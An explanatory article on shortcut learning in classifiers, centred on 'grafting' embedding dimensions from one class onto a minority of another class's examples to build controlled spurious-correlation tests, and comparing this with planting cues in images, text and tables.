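# Testing classifiers for shortcut learning by grafting one class's features onto another class's examples

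## What a shortcut is and why researchers build tests for it

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, for example by labelling a photograph "cow" or "camel". A learning algorithm derives the sorting rule from training data, a collection of examples that already have labels, and researchers then check the rule on test data not used in training. Shortcut learning is a common failure in which the classifier scores well by using something that happens to accompany the label in the available data, and fails on examples where the two don't occur together. Grafting is one way to test for this failure. An experimenter takes real labelled data and gives a minority of the examples in each class some features from the other class, and so knows from the start which features mislead and how often.

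Many image classifiers work in two stages. A large pretrained network turns the photograph into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers, and a smaller classifier assigns a label from that list. *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues, 2024), the paper that describes grafting under that name, used the network DINOv2, which represents each image by 768 numbers, called dimensions. A feature is any property of the input that a classifier could use, whether people have a word for it (a hump, sand) or not (the value in dimension 301).

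### Cows, camels and the background

The field's standard example of a shortcut comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). In a collection of cow and camel photographs, most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert. A neural network trained on these pictures labels green landscapes "cow" and beige landscapes "camel", and it misclassifies an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach.

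The cow-and-camel example is a thought experiment, though later papers have retold it as a result. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), for instance, credits a trained cow-and-camel network to Beery, Van Horn and Perona's *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018). That paper actually showed the output of a commercial tagging service on three photographs of cows. The service returned "cow" with 0.99 confidence for the photograph in an alpine pasture. For the two by the sea, the top five tags included "water" and "beach" but not "cow". Three photographs illustrate the problem but are too few to measure it. The paper's main experiment used camera traps, which are fixed cameras that a passing animal sets off. A classifier got 19% of the images wrong at locations it had seen in training and 41% wrong at new ones, though the animals at both came from the same region. A new location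 changes the background, lighting and viewpoint together, so the rise in error cannot be attributed to any one of them.

In the cow and camel example, the animal's shape is a core feature, one that stays tied to the label when the data change. The background is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data but not in balanced test data, where each animal appears equally often on each background. A spurious feature becomes a shortcut once a model relies on it. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) emphasizes this distinction between spurious features and shortcuts. Whether a feature is spurious depends on the data and the task, and can often be determined by counting examples, but finding out whether a model uses it as a shortcut requires testing the model.

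The same survey notes that which features are relevant depends on the task. For somebody sorting the photographs by habitat, the background would be the core feature and the animal the distraction. The survey also distinguishes two sources of spurious correlations. Some exist in the world (cows really do spend their time on grass), while others come from how people gather data, as when a photographer's signature appears only on the pictures of one class. More careful collection can remove a stray signature, but it will not by itself remove the correlation between cows and grass.

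*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) gives a stricter definition, which splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part must carry information about the label that the core part lacks, and during deployment it must carry none. If the shape of the animal always determined the label, the background could add no information, so the definition would not count the background as spurious, even for a network that used nothing else. The looser definition, which compares training data with balanced test data, covers that case too.

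Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* to show why ordinary testing can miss a shortcut. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the shapes moved to other positions. At least three rules fit the training images: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules pass a test whose images come from the same source as the training images. The usual practice of randomly splitting one dataset into training and test parts produces this kind of test.

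Models do not always rely on the better predictor. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract and use it) in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They generated artificial data with one core and one shortcut feature and varied both properties. When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When the gap in availability was large enough, networks favored the more available feature even if it was the worse predictor. Linear models showed little of this bias, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

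### Four groups, and the accuracy of the worst one

Two classes and one spurious feature with two values divide the examples into four groups. Let y be the label (0 for cow, 1 for camel) and s the spurious feature (0 for pasture, 1 for desert). Harutyunyan and colleagues number the groups by the formula g = 2y + s. The background matches the label in groups 0 and 3, which are the majority groups, and doesn't match it in groups 1 and 2, which are the minority groups.

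The counts below are invented and describe a test set of 1,000 photographs. As in the training data, one animal in ten appears against the "wrong" background.

| Group g | Animal and background | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cow, pasture (majority) | 450 | 447 | 99.3% |
| 1 | Cow, desert (minority) | 50 | 34 | 68.0% |
| 2 | Camel, pasture (minority) | 50 | 20 | 40.0% |
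| 3 | Camel, desert (majority) | 450 | 449 | 99.8% |
| All | | 1,000 | 950 | 95.0% |

The classifier's average accuracy is 95%, but it gets most camels on pasture wrong. A rule based only on the ground would still score 90%. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy over all combinations of label and spurious feature, here 40%. If the four groups were equally common in the test set and the accuracy in each stayed the same, the average would drop to about 77%.

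Real networks show such gaps. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) report that a standard network averaged 97.3% test accuracy on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs on land or water backgrounds, but reached only 60.0% in its worst group. The gap didn't appear in training, where the network classified at least 99.9% of images correctly even in its worst group. It had fitted the few exceptions in the training set without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

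### Four kinds of classifier

The grafting experiments compare four methods of making predictions from labelled examples that differ in how exposed they are to a spurious feature.

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary way to train a model, looks for the lowest average error on the training examples and takes no account of groups. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model trained with ERM will favour a spurious feature that correlates strongly with the label and is easier to learn than the core feature.

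GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the error of whichever group has the highest error, so it needs a group label for every training example, though not for the test examples. GroupDRO alone is not enough, because once a network fits every training example, no group has training error left to reduce. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, Sagawa and colleagues measured 41.1% worst-group accuracy for both GroupDRO and ERM under standard settings. When a strong penalty kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, GroupDRO reached 86.7% and ERM 37.8%.

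A 1-NN (one-nearest-neighbour) classifier has nothing to train. It finds the training example whose embedding is closest to the new example's and copies its label. Whether the background misleads it depends on the embedding. If changing the scenery moves a picture's embedding further than changing the animal does, the nearest neighbour of a cow in the desert will be a camel.

An in-context learner classifies a new example using labelled examples in its input, without changing its weights, the internal numbers set during training. Large language models do this when a prompt includes a few worked examples. Harutyunyan and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind such models, to read a sequence of image embeddings with their labels and then classify one more image. They hoped it might learn a more robust method of classification than those people have designed by hand. Conventional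 training on a single task did not work because the network memorised the task and ignored the examples in its input. Its worst-group accuracy was about the same with 512 examples as with 2.

### Why found data make poor tests

Comparing such methods requires data with a spurious feature. For years, researchers have used datasets that already contain one, but this approach has several problems.

Often nobody knows what the misleading feature is. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) recounts that about a fifth of the horse pictures in Pascal VOC, a widely used image collection, turned out to carry a source tag, which models used to recognise horses. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, studied features that, unlike a tag, people cannot see, such as the traces that JPEG compression or a particular camera leaves in the pixels. They found that these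 traces correlate with image content in ImageNet and LAION, two large collections that researchers use to pretrain image networks. For example, football pictures tend to be taken with longer lenses than pictures of plots of land.

Even when the feature is known, researchers need a label for it on every example, such as whether a photograph shows pasture or desert, before they can compute worst-group accuracy or run GroupDRO. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that these labels rarely exist in practice, and the automated tool they tried as a substitute struggled when the minority groups were very small. Small groups also make accuracy estimates imprecise. In the invented table, a single photograph changes a minority group's accuracy by two points. Tuning is difficult too, because the data set aside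 for it normally has the same correlation as the training set and therefore contains few exceptions.

A dataset can also contain several misleading features at once. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) observes that they can vary in location, co-occur with different relevant features, or appear in only some of the images. In experiments on a nine-class version of ImageNet, *MiMu* (2025) found that classifiers relied strongly on backgrounds and weakly on watermarks. When the training data contained both, performance was mostly between the levels found with each alone. A low score on data with several such features therefore does not show which of them lowered it, or how much each would lower it alone.

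Finally, researchers cannot choose the strength of a correlation they find in existing data. Stojnić and colleagues measured the association between class and JPEG settings with Cramér's V, a statistic that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). It was 0.047 in the standard ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version, and networks trained on the larger version were more sensitive to traces of these settings. This is consistent with the idea that networks rely more on stronger correlations, but the two datasets also differ in size and classes, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

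### What a constructed test offers

Stojnić and colleagues dealt with the last problem by creating the correlation themselves. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 combinations of JPEG settings, then recompressed every training image, using its class's combination with a chosen probability and a random combination otherwise. At probability zero, the trained network's embeddings contained almost no information about JPEG settings. As the probability rose, they contained more, and at the higher probabilities accuracy on the original test images fell. Accuracy rose on test images recompressed in the same way as the training set. This is much better evidence than the comparison of two collections, because the images and classes stay the same and only the strength of the planted correlation varies.

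The approach also applies to data other than pictures. Tanaka and colleagues tested models that use summary statistics of a mathematical function to predict which of two search algorithms will do better at finding its lowest point. Both algorithms use only the order of the function's values, so stretching the scale unevenly while preserving that order changes some of the statistics but not the algorithms' performance. A model that used all the statistics had an R² (the share of variation it accounts for) of 0.85 on the original test functions and 0.23 on the stretched ones, while a model limited to statistics that stretching cannot affect scored 0.45 on both. Since stretching did not change the right answers, the first model's drop can only come from reliance on information irrelevant to the task.

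A constructed test gives the experimenter a known misleading feature, a correct group label for every example without extra labeling work, and control over how often the feature misleads. Geirhos and colleagues say a good test for shortcuts should have a clear difference between training and test data, a well-defined intended solution, and enough difficulty that most current models struggle. Experimenters can guarantee the first two when they construct the test, but they have to check the third by running models on it, because the test is useless if no model relies on the planted feature.

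Grafting adds a shortcut to ordinary labelled data. In a dataset of cats and dogs, for example, the experimenter picks one cat in ten, replaces some of its features with those of a random dog and keeps the label "cat", then does the reverse to one dog in ten. These features are dimensions of the embedding, so the pictures themselves don't change. After grafting, the class these features indicate matches the label for nine animals in ten. Choosing different classes and features gives a new task. Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted many such tasks and found few suitable datasets, so they trained their in-context learner on four million sequences of examples made by grafting.

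## The grafting operation step by step

Each of those four million sequences is a small classification task with its own pair of plant or animal species and its own misleading feature. Harutyunyan and colleagues build each one in seven steps.

### The algorithm

1. Pick two categories at random. Call them class A (label 0) and class B (label 1), and draw 200 photographs of each without repeats.
2. Represent every photograph by its 768-number DINOv2 embedding.
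3. Draw a block size k, with every whole number from 0 to 199 equally likely.
4. Draw k of the 768 dimensions at random. They form the grafted block, which stays the same throughout the task.
5. Choose 10% of the examples in each class at random, which makes 20 of the 200.
6. For each chosen example, pick an example of the other class as the donor, and replace the chosen example's values in the block with the donor's.
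7. Keep every label as it was.

Let K be the set of dimensions in the block, x the embedding of a chosen example, and d the embedding of its donor. The grafted embedding x′ has x′(j) = d(j) for every dimension j in K and x′(j) = x(j) for every other dimension.

The spurious feature s indicates which class the block's values come from, with 0 for class A and 1 for class B. An untouched class A example has y = 0 and s = 0, and a grafted one has y = 0 and s = 1.

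The network in step 2 is frozen, meaning that its weights stay fixed. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, set out to produce image features that work across many tasks without further training. They trained a network with a billion parameters and then used it to train a series of smaller ones (distillation), one of which Harutyunyan's group used. Because all the methods under comparison receive the same embeddings, a difference in their scores comes from how they classify the embeddings. Freezing the network also means that producing tasks takes little computation. The public code for the experiments, *incontext_spurious* from YerevaNN (the laboratory of three of the four authors), first extracts and saves the embeddings, so making a task afterwards only requires copying numbers.

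The average block has about 100 dimensions, or 13% of the embedding, and the largest has 199, or 26%. One task in 200 draws k = 0 and is left unchanged, so about 20,000 of the four million sequences are ordinary classification problems with no planted feature. Because the dimensions are drawn at random, nearly all the remaining tasks have different misleading features. The 10% in step 5 is low enough that the block still predicts the label well, but it leaves 20 counterexamples in each class.

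Grafting turns part of the real evidence for a class into a spurious feature by making it unreliable, without adding anything foreign to the data. Before step 6, the block is an ordinary part of the embedding and may help a lot or a little to tell the classes apart. After step 6, the block comes from the labelled class in only 90% of examples, while the remaining dimensions still come from that class in every example.

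### A worked example with twelve dimensions

Harutyunyan and colleagues illustrate the operation with two classes of five examples, each with a 12-dimensional embedding. Three of the dimensions form the block. The operation swaps the block's values between example 2 of class A and example 2 of class B, and between example 5 of class A and example 4 of class B. The other nine dimensions of these four examples don't change, and neither do the other six examples.

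With the group formula g = 2y + s from the previous section, the ten examples now fall into these groups:

| Group | Label | Block values from | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (majority) | A | A | A1, A3, A4 |
| 1 (minority) | A | B | A2, A5 |
| 2 (minority) | B | A | B2, B4 |
| 3 (majority) | B | B | B1, B3, B5 |

The drawing exaggerates the share of minority examples to make them visible. Two in five are minority examples (40%), compared with 10% in the experiments. A classifier that used only the block, and could always tell which class its values came from, would get six of these ten examples right. In a real task of 400 examples, it would get 360 right.

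The block size is more realistic, since three of 12 dimensions is 25%, near the top of the range in the experiments. Overall, the illustration changes 12 of its 120 numbers, or 10%. A real task has 307,200 numbers (400 examples with 768 each), and grafting an average-sized block into 40 examples changes about 4,000 numbers, or 1.3%.

### Swapping and overwriting

Step 6 does not specify what happens to the donor. In their main text, Harutyunyan and colleagues write that they "overwrite" features of the chosen cats with those of random dogs, which would leave the donor's own values unchanged. But the caption of the 12-dimension illustration describes a two-way swap, in which the donor receives the other example's values and becomes a minority example too. They kept that caption in the 2026 version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. YerevaNN's instructions for the code cover extracting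 embeddings and training models, but not the grafting step. Either reading gives 20 minority examples per class.

The difference is easiest to see in a single dimension of the block. The values below are invented. In the third column, A2 swaps with B2 and A5 with B4, as in the illustration. In the last column, the same four examples receive values from random donors. A2 and A5 both get B5's value, B2 gets A4's, and B4 gets A3's.

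| Example | Original value | After swapping | After overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| A3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A5 | 3 | 10 | 9 |
| B1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| B2 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| B3 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| B4 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| B5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Average of A | 2.0 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Average of B | 8.0 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| Average of all ten | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.4 |

Swapping only rearranges the same ten numbers, so their overall average and spread cannot change. Rescaling each dimension by its overall average and spread, a common preparatory step in machine learning, would therefore use the same figures with or without the grafts. Overwriting loses some values (here 1, 3, 6 and 10) and repeats others, so the overall average changes by chance. With 200 examples per class, the change will usually be small.

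On average, both versions shrink the gap between the two classes in the block by the same amount. If the class averages in one dimension are a and b, and a share m of each class carries the other's values, the expected average of class A becomes (1 − m)a + mb and that of class B becomes (1 − m)b + ma, so the gap shrinks to 1 − 2m times its original size. In the table, m is 0.4 and the gap falls from 6 to 1.2 in both columns. The actual experiments use m = 0.1, which would leave four fifths of the gap.

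Overwriting also creates partial duplicates. The value 9 now appears in A2, A5 and B5. In a full block, these three examples would agree in every grafted dimension, even though one has a different label from the other two. This will happen often at the real scale. If 20 examples draw their donors independently from 200, the chance that at least two share a donor is about 63%. Even a donor used only once normally has a copy of its block in the opposite class. Swapping avoids this because each block still occurs exactly once. The duplicates matter most to methods that compare examples with each other, such as 1-NN, because identical blocks add nothing to the distance between two examples.

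An experimenter who overwrites has to take the donors' values from an untouched copy of the data. Suppose the program first grafts 20 cats and then picks donors for 20 dogs from among all 200 cats. By then, one cat in ten carries dog values, so on average two of the 20 dogs would receive dog values instead of cat values. The records would list those two as minority examples even though their blocks agree with their label. Swapping values between fixed pairs avoids this problem.

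Overwriting is more flexible than swapping, however. Each swap produces one minority example in each class, so both classes must have the same number of minority examples, but real spurious features can be uneven across classes. In CelebA portraits, which are classified as blond or non-blond, men and women are about equally common among the non-blond people, but few of the blond people are men. An experimenter could imitate this by overwriting half of one class and a tenth of the other, which swapping alone cannot do. For tasks with equal shares, swapping looks like the cleaner choice because it changes only which examples have which values in the block.

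### From 5,089 categories to four million tasks

The photographs come from iNaturalist, a website where volunteers record sightings of plants and animals. *The iNaturalist Species Classification and Detection Dataset* (Van Horn, Mac Aodha and colleagues, 2017) describes a research collection made from part of the site's archive, with 5,089 categories, most of them species. The collection has 579,184 training images, an average of 114 per category, but the largest category has 435 times as many as the smallest.

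Harutyunyan and colleagues kept only the categories with at least 500 images, which left 239, fewer than one in twenty. They did not explain the threshold, but they may have chosen it because of the number of images each task needs. They set aside half of the images in each training category for validation, so a category with exactly 500 has 250 left. A task uses 200 of these as labelled examples and draws new images for the classifier to sort from the other 50, whereas a category with 400 images would have none left to draw from.

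The cut also favours species people like to photograph. In the full collection, birds make up 964 categories and average 222 training images each, about twice the overall average, so they are probably over-represented among the 239. This affects how hard the tasks are, because two randomly chosen categories may be two similar birds or a bird and a mushroom.

Of the 239 categories, 191 were used for the training tasks and 48 were held out. The 48 include every remaining amphibian and mammal, along with a random tenth of the categories. Judging by these proportions, amphibians and mammals make up about half of the 48. They test whether a learner can handle whole branches of the animal kingdom missing from its training tasks, while the random tenth adds unfamiliar species from more familiar branches. In the main tests, both classes in each task come from the 48.

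The 191 training categories can form 18,145 pairs, so four million tasks use each pair about 220 times on average. Each task uses a new draw of photographs and a new block. A learner that memorised what separates two species would still face a different unreliable part of the embedding the next time it saw that pair.

The pipeline does not remove shortcuts already in the photographs. Van Horn and colleagues kept all of one person's pictures of a species on the same side of the training/test split, so that a familiar camera or location could not help a classifier. In a grafted training task, the labelled examples and the new images come from the same pool of each category's photographs, so a photographer's habits may show up in both. Grafting adds a known misleading feature to any such unknown shortcuts.

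### Balanced queries

A query is an example that the model has to classify without seeing its label. If the experimenter grafted 10% of the queries too, a model that relied on the block would still be right about nine times in ten. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore graft 50% of the queries in each class. The block has to consist of the same dimensions as in the labelled examples, since the purpose is to break the link that those examples contain. A full training task has 400 labelled examples and 400 queries:

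| Group | Label | Block values from | Labelled examples | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | A | 180 | 100 |
| 1 | A | B | 20 | 100 |
| 2 | B | A | 20 | 100 |
| 3 | B | B | 180 | 100 |

Of the 200 labelled examples whose block comes from class B, 180 belong to class B, compared with 100 of the 200 queries with such a block. A rule that uses only the block is therefore right at most 90% of the time on the labelled examples and at most 50% of the time on the queries. For a rule that uses only the other dimensions, the evidence is of the same kind in both sets.

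The queries come from photographs that are not among the labelled examples, but the same photograph can be used more than once. In the smallest training categories, 200 queries come from about 50 photographs, so each photograph appears four times on average and may appear both with and without a graft.

The published description applies grafting to the queries as a set, which suggests that the donors are other queries. If a query instead took its block from a labelled example, it would exactly match an example of the wrong class in those dimensions. A 1-NN classifier would then do worse than on a natural query, more because of the copying than because of the spurious feature.

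During training, a query follows every labelled example, so the in-context learner is trained to predict from one labelled example, then two, and so on up to 400. The transformer cannot attend to earlier queries, so its only evidence about a task is the labelled examples, where the block is right 90% of the time. The queries have to be balanced at every length. On a version of Waterbirds with a strengthened background signal, Harutyunyan and colleagues tried balancing only the last query of each sequence. The resulting model did much better at the full length than one trained without balancing, but about as poorly at intermediate lengths, where training had still rewarded using the background.

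The final evaluation uses 8,192 tasks per method, each with a single query, and the groups are balanced across these queries. ERM and GroupDRO train a new classifier for every task.

### Small classes get no grafts

Ten percent of a class is not always a whole number. Harutyunyan and colleagues note that their program grafts no examples at all when a class has fewer than 10, which is what happens if it rounds down. The following table applies that rule to the sizes at which they tested:

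| Labelled examples in the task | Per class | Grafted per class | Actual minority ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 16 | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| 32 | 16 | 1 | 6.3% |
| 64 | 32 | 3 | 9.4% |
| 128 | 64 | 6 | 9.4% |
| 256 | 128 | 12 | 9.4% |
| 400 | 200 | 20 | 10.0% |

In the three smallest tasks, the block agrees with the label in every labelled example. Nothing in these examples distinguishes the block from the rest of the embedding, so no method could learn from them that it is unreliable. The team therefore regards its results from tasks with fewer than 20 labelled examples as less informative. At these sizes, a wrong answer on a grafted query shows only that the block influenced the prediction.

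The step from 16 to 32 examples therefore both doubles the data and introduces the first counterexample in each class. From 32 to 64, the minority ratio also rises by half, so part of any improvement may come from the higher ratio. An experimenter could avoid the jump by grafting each example independently with a probability of 10%, which keeps the average ratio at 10% for every size. The number of grafts would then vary from task to task, and a class of eight examples would still have none in 43% of cases.

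## Planting the feature in images, text, tables or embeddings

Grafting changes the numbers a network has already computed from a photograph. Most other constructed tests plant the misleading feature earlier, in the photograph, text or table, so the model has to process it with the rest of the input. Where the feature is planted affects how precisely the experimenter controls it and which parts of the model the test covers.

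### Birds on borrowed backgrounds

Waterbirds, the dataset on which an ordinary network reached only 60.0% in its worst group, consists of collages. Sagawa and colleagues started from a collection of bird photographs that comes with an outline of every bird. They cut each bird out and pasted it onto a scene from Places, a collection of landscape and interior photographs. The water backgrounds show an ocean or a natural lake, and the land backgrounds a bamboo or broadleaf forest. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, have the label "waterbird", and all other species are "landbirds". In the training set, 95% of each class appear on the matching background:

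| Group | Training images |
|---|---|
| Landbird on land (majority) | 3,498 |
| Landbird on water (minority) | 184 |
| Waterbird on land (minority) | 56 |
| Waterbird on water (majority) | 1,057 |
| All | 4,795 |

More than three quarters of the Waterbirds training images show landbirds. The 56 waterbirds on land belong to the rarer class and are also exceptions within it, so a low score on that group can reflect either kind of rarity. Grafted tasks avoid this confusion by using 200 examples of each class. In the validation and test sets of Waterbirds, half of each class appears on land and half on water. Sagawa and colleagues could balance these sets only because they made the images themselves, whereas they had no way to produce more images of blond men for CelebA.

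Both the bird and the scenery in a Waterbirds image are real, and the experimenter controls how they are paired. The combination can look odd, such as a gull in a bamboo forest with the wrong size or lighting. But every image is a collage, including those in the majority groups, so traces of cutting and pasting don't reveal which birds are on the "wrong" background.

Newer tools can do this without a full set of outlines. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, trained a network on 287 labelled Waterbirds images to separate birds from backgrounds. A second network fills the hole where the bird was. The program then pastes each bird onto the background of a random photograph from a randomly chosen class, so half the time the background comes from the other class. This is the closest thing to grafting in pixels, although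 it is meant to remove a shortcut rather than plant one.

Roder and Schweighofer also removed all 240 minority images from the training set. Worst-group accuracy fell from 74.9% to 33.4% for ordinary training and from 82.2% to 27.6% for GroupDRO. Background swapping scored 13.1 points higher than the next-best method, which reached 79.1%. How well the hole was filled mattered little, and even scrambled pixels gave strong results. Crude composites seem good enough to break the link between bird and background, at least for training.

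### Dominoes, squares and noise

A simpler way to combine two real images is to stack them. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, put a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection above a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10. Each of the 50,000 training images showed either a zero above a car or a one above a truck. The networks used only the digit. When the team shuffled the digits among the test images, performance dropped to chance, but shuffling the vehicles made essentially no difference.

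When the digit always matches the label, the training data gives no evidence that the digit is the wrong feature to use. Later versions of these "dominoes" include exceptions. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) used correlations of 100%, 99% and 95% between digit and label, and tried clothing or other digits in the bottom half. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) used 95% and added a test in which the top half is black, to measure how well a network can classify by the vehicle alone.

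In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025), Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues extended the dominoes to ten classes. They also built a dataset of paired digits in which the left digit determines the label and the brighter right digit is a misleading cue. In their view, such semi-synthetic datasets are popular because the inputs are fairly realistic, yet the experimenter can control the share of exceptions and the difficulty of each feature.

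Each half of a domino is a real image, and because the halves don't overlap, the experimenter can shuffle or blank one without changing the other. However, the combined image is artificial. A network could pass the test by ignoring the top half of every image, and few natural shortcuts are so easy to avoid.

Smaller additions leave more of the original picture intact. *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (2023) put a coloured square in every training image. At a "training bias" of 70, 70% of the images in one class have a blue square and 30% have a red one, with the proportions reversed in the other class. Because the squares cover some pixels in both classes, the planted cue is the square's colour rather than its presence.

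Real shortcuts in medical images include chest drains, which appear on X-rays of patients already treated for a collapsed lung. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) imitated such objects by placing small squares in a fixed or random position on chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. They also added faint random noise to whole images to imitate the traces of a particular scanner.

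The noise changed detection rates even in a network trained on clean images. Such a network can't have learned the planted shortcut, so it should detect about the same share of diseased cases whether the planted feature agrees with the label or contradicts it. Boland and colleagues found that the two shares differed by about 0.05 for the squares on skin images, but by 0.41 for the noise. They suspect that noise destroys useful texture in the image.

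This makes the results for noise hard to interpret. At the weakest correlation in the experiment, a network trained on skin images with planted noise had a difference of 0.25, smaller than that of the network trained on clean images. Without that comparison, the 0.25 would have looked like reliance on a shortcut. Experimenters need the same comparison whenever they plant anything that can damage the core feature.

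### Generated scenes

Image generators can plant a background without cutting and pasting. For *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023), a text-to-image model produced 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds in six settings, such as desert, jungle and snow. The prompts specified the breed and setting, and varied the fur colour, pose and time of day. Because the generator sometimes left out the dog, a second model captioned each picture, and the team discarded pictures whose captions lacked important words such as "dog".

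In the simpler version of the test, each breed appears in its own setting in 97% of its pictures in one part of the training data and 87% in another. The remaining pictures show a setting that all four breeds share. At test time, every breed appears in a setting that belonged to another breed. A classifier that used only the background would get every test picture wrong, but it would get half right on the balanced Waterbirds test set, so scores on the two tests are not directly comparable.

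Fully generated pictures look natural and have no pasted edges, and the experimenter can make as many of each combination as needed. But a caption that mentions a dog doesn't guarantee the right breed, and the generator may add unplanned cues to the planted one, for example by drawing a breed differently in snow than on a beach.

Spawrious comes in easy, medium and hard versions. Lynch and colleagues chose them by measuring how well ordinary training did on different combinations of breeds and backgrounds, and they offer no theory of why some are harder. With the smaller of two networks, ordinary training scored 72%, 70% and 66% on the easy, medium and hard versions of the simpler test. GroupDRO scored 69%, 72% and 61%, so for that method the medium version was no harder than the easy one. These differences suggest that the difficulty ranking depends partly on the training method used to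 establish it, though they are not much larger than the variation between runs.

### Words in a text and columns in a table

The simplest way to plant a feature in text is to add a word. In *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features*, Bao, Chang and Barzilay (2022) inserted artificial words into beer reviews. For other datasets, they used a property the examples already had, such as the background in Waterbirds. Insertion let them control how strongly the feature correlated with the label. In all three beer-review tasks, the correlation was exactly 0.60 in one part of the training data and 0.80 in the other. For existing properties, the correlation ranged from 0.31 to 0.66 and differed from task to task.

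In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) inserted a word associated with one class before function words such as "the" and "of" throughout each text. The word agreed with the label 70% of the time in one half of the training data, 90% in the other, and never in the test data. They first corrupted 20% of the labels, because the genuine content of the text might otherwise have been enough to predict the label without the inserted word. This makes the test harder, but it also means that the core feature no longer always agrees with the label.

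This method keeps all the original words, but the result is not something a person would write. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, object that earlier insertion studies cover only extreme cases. They instead replaced actors' names in film reviews, matching the gender so that the sentences still made sense. One name appeared only in positive training reviews and another only in negative ones, and together they occurred in about 0.3% of the training reviews. In the test, GPT-2, an early language model, correctly classified 84% of positive reviews with the original name and 54% with the "negative" actor's name. For negative reviews, accuracy fell from 70% to 33% with the "positive" actor's name. Since each review was tested with both the original and the substituted name, the change in accuracy must come from the name. However, a real name can have associations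 of its own, unlike an invented word.

Experimenters can also create a correlation without inserting anything. Grunenwald and colleagues discarded examples until an existing property of the text agreed with the label in 70% or 90% of those that remained. Every remaining text is authentic, but the method throws data away and requires the experimenter to detect the property reliably.

Tables seem ideal for planting because each column is a separate feature. In *Entangled by Design*, Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026) generated artificial data modelled on hospital records, with some columns for a patient's true health and others for distortions from the hospital's equipment. To see which columns a model used, they replaced an example's equipment columns with values from elsewhere and recorded how much the prediction changed. They then did the same with the health columns and divided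 the first change by the second.

They also show that this comparison fails if the two signals share one column. Suppose the column contains x = c + αs, where c is the health signal, s the distortion and α its strength, and the model multiplies x by a weight w. Changing s by Δs moves the prediction by wαΔs, and changing c by Δc moves it by wΔc. The ratio of these changes is αΔs/Δc, which does not depend on w, so it is the same whatever the model has learned. A swap can therefore diagnose reliance only when the core and spurious features are in separate positions.

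Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Prior*, had a purpose close to that of Harutyunyan's group when they planted columns in artificial tables for training in-context learners. The planted column is a noisy copy of the label in the labelled rows, but its link to the label is weaker or reversed in the query rows. The experimenter can choose how accurate the copy is, but it has no connection to anything else in the table.

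### The encoder changes the strength of the cue

An experimenter who plants a cue in an image's pixels controls how often the cue misleads. But if the classifier works on embeddings, the strength of the cue in its input depends on the encoder, the network that produces the embeddings.

Harutyunyan and colleagues measured this for Waterbirds with linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a weighted sum of an embedding's numbers, and its accuracy indicates how easily that property can be extracted from the embedding. With 512 training examples, a probe on DINOv2 embeddings was about 65% accurate for the background and about 95% accurate for the type of bird. On embeddings from ResNet-50, an older image network, accuracy was about 81% for the background and 85% for the type of bird.

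The photographs and the pairing of birds with backgrounds were the same for both encoders. The background was almost as easy to detect as the bird in embeddings from ResNet-50, but much harder to detect than the bird in those from DINOv2, which represents objects better than their surroundings. A classifier could therefore do well on Waterbirds with DINOv2 embeddings simply because the encoder had already suppressed most of the shortcut. Harutyunyan and colleagues give this explanation for why 1-NN performs well on Waterbirds.

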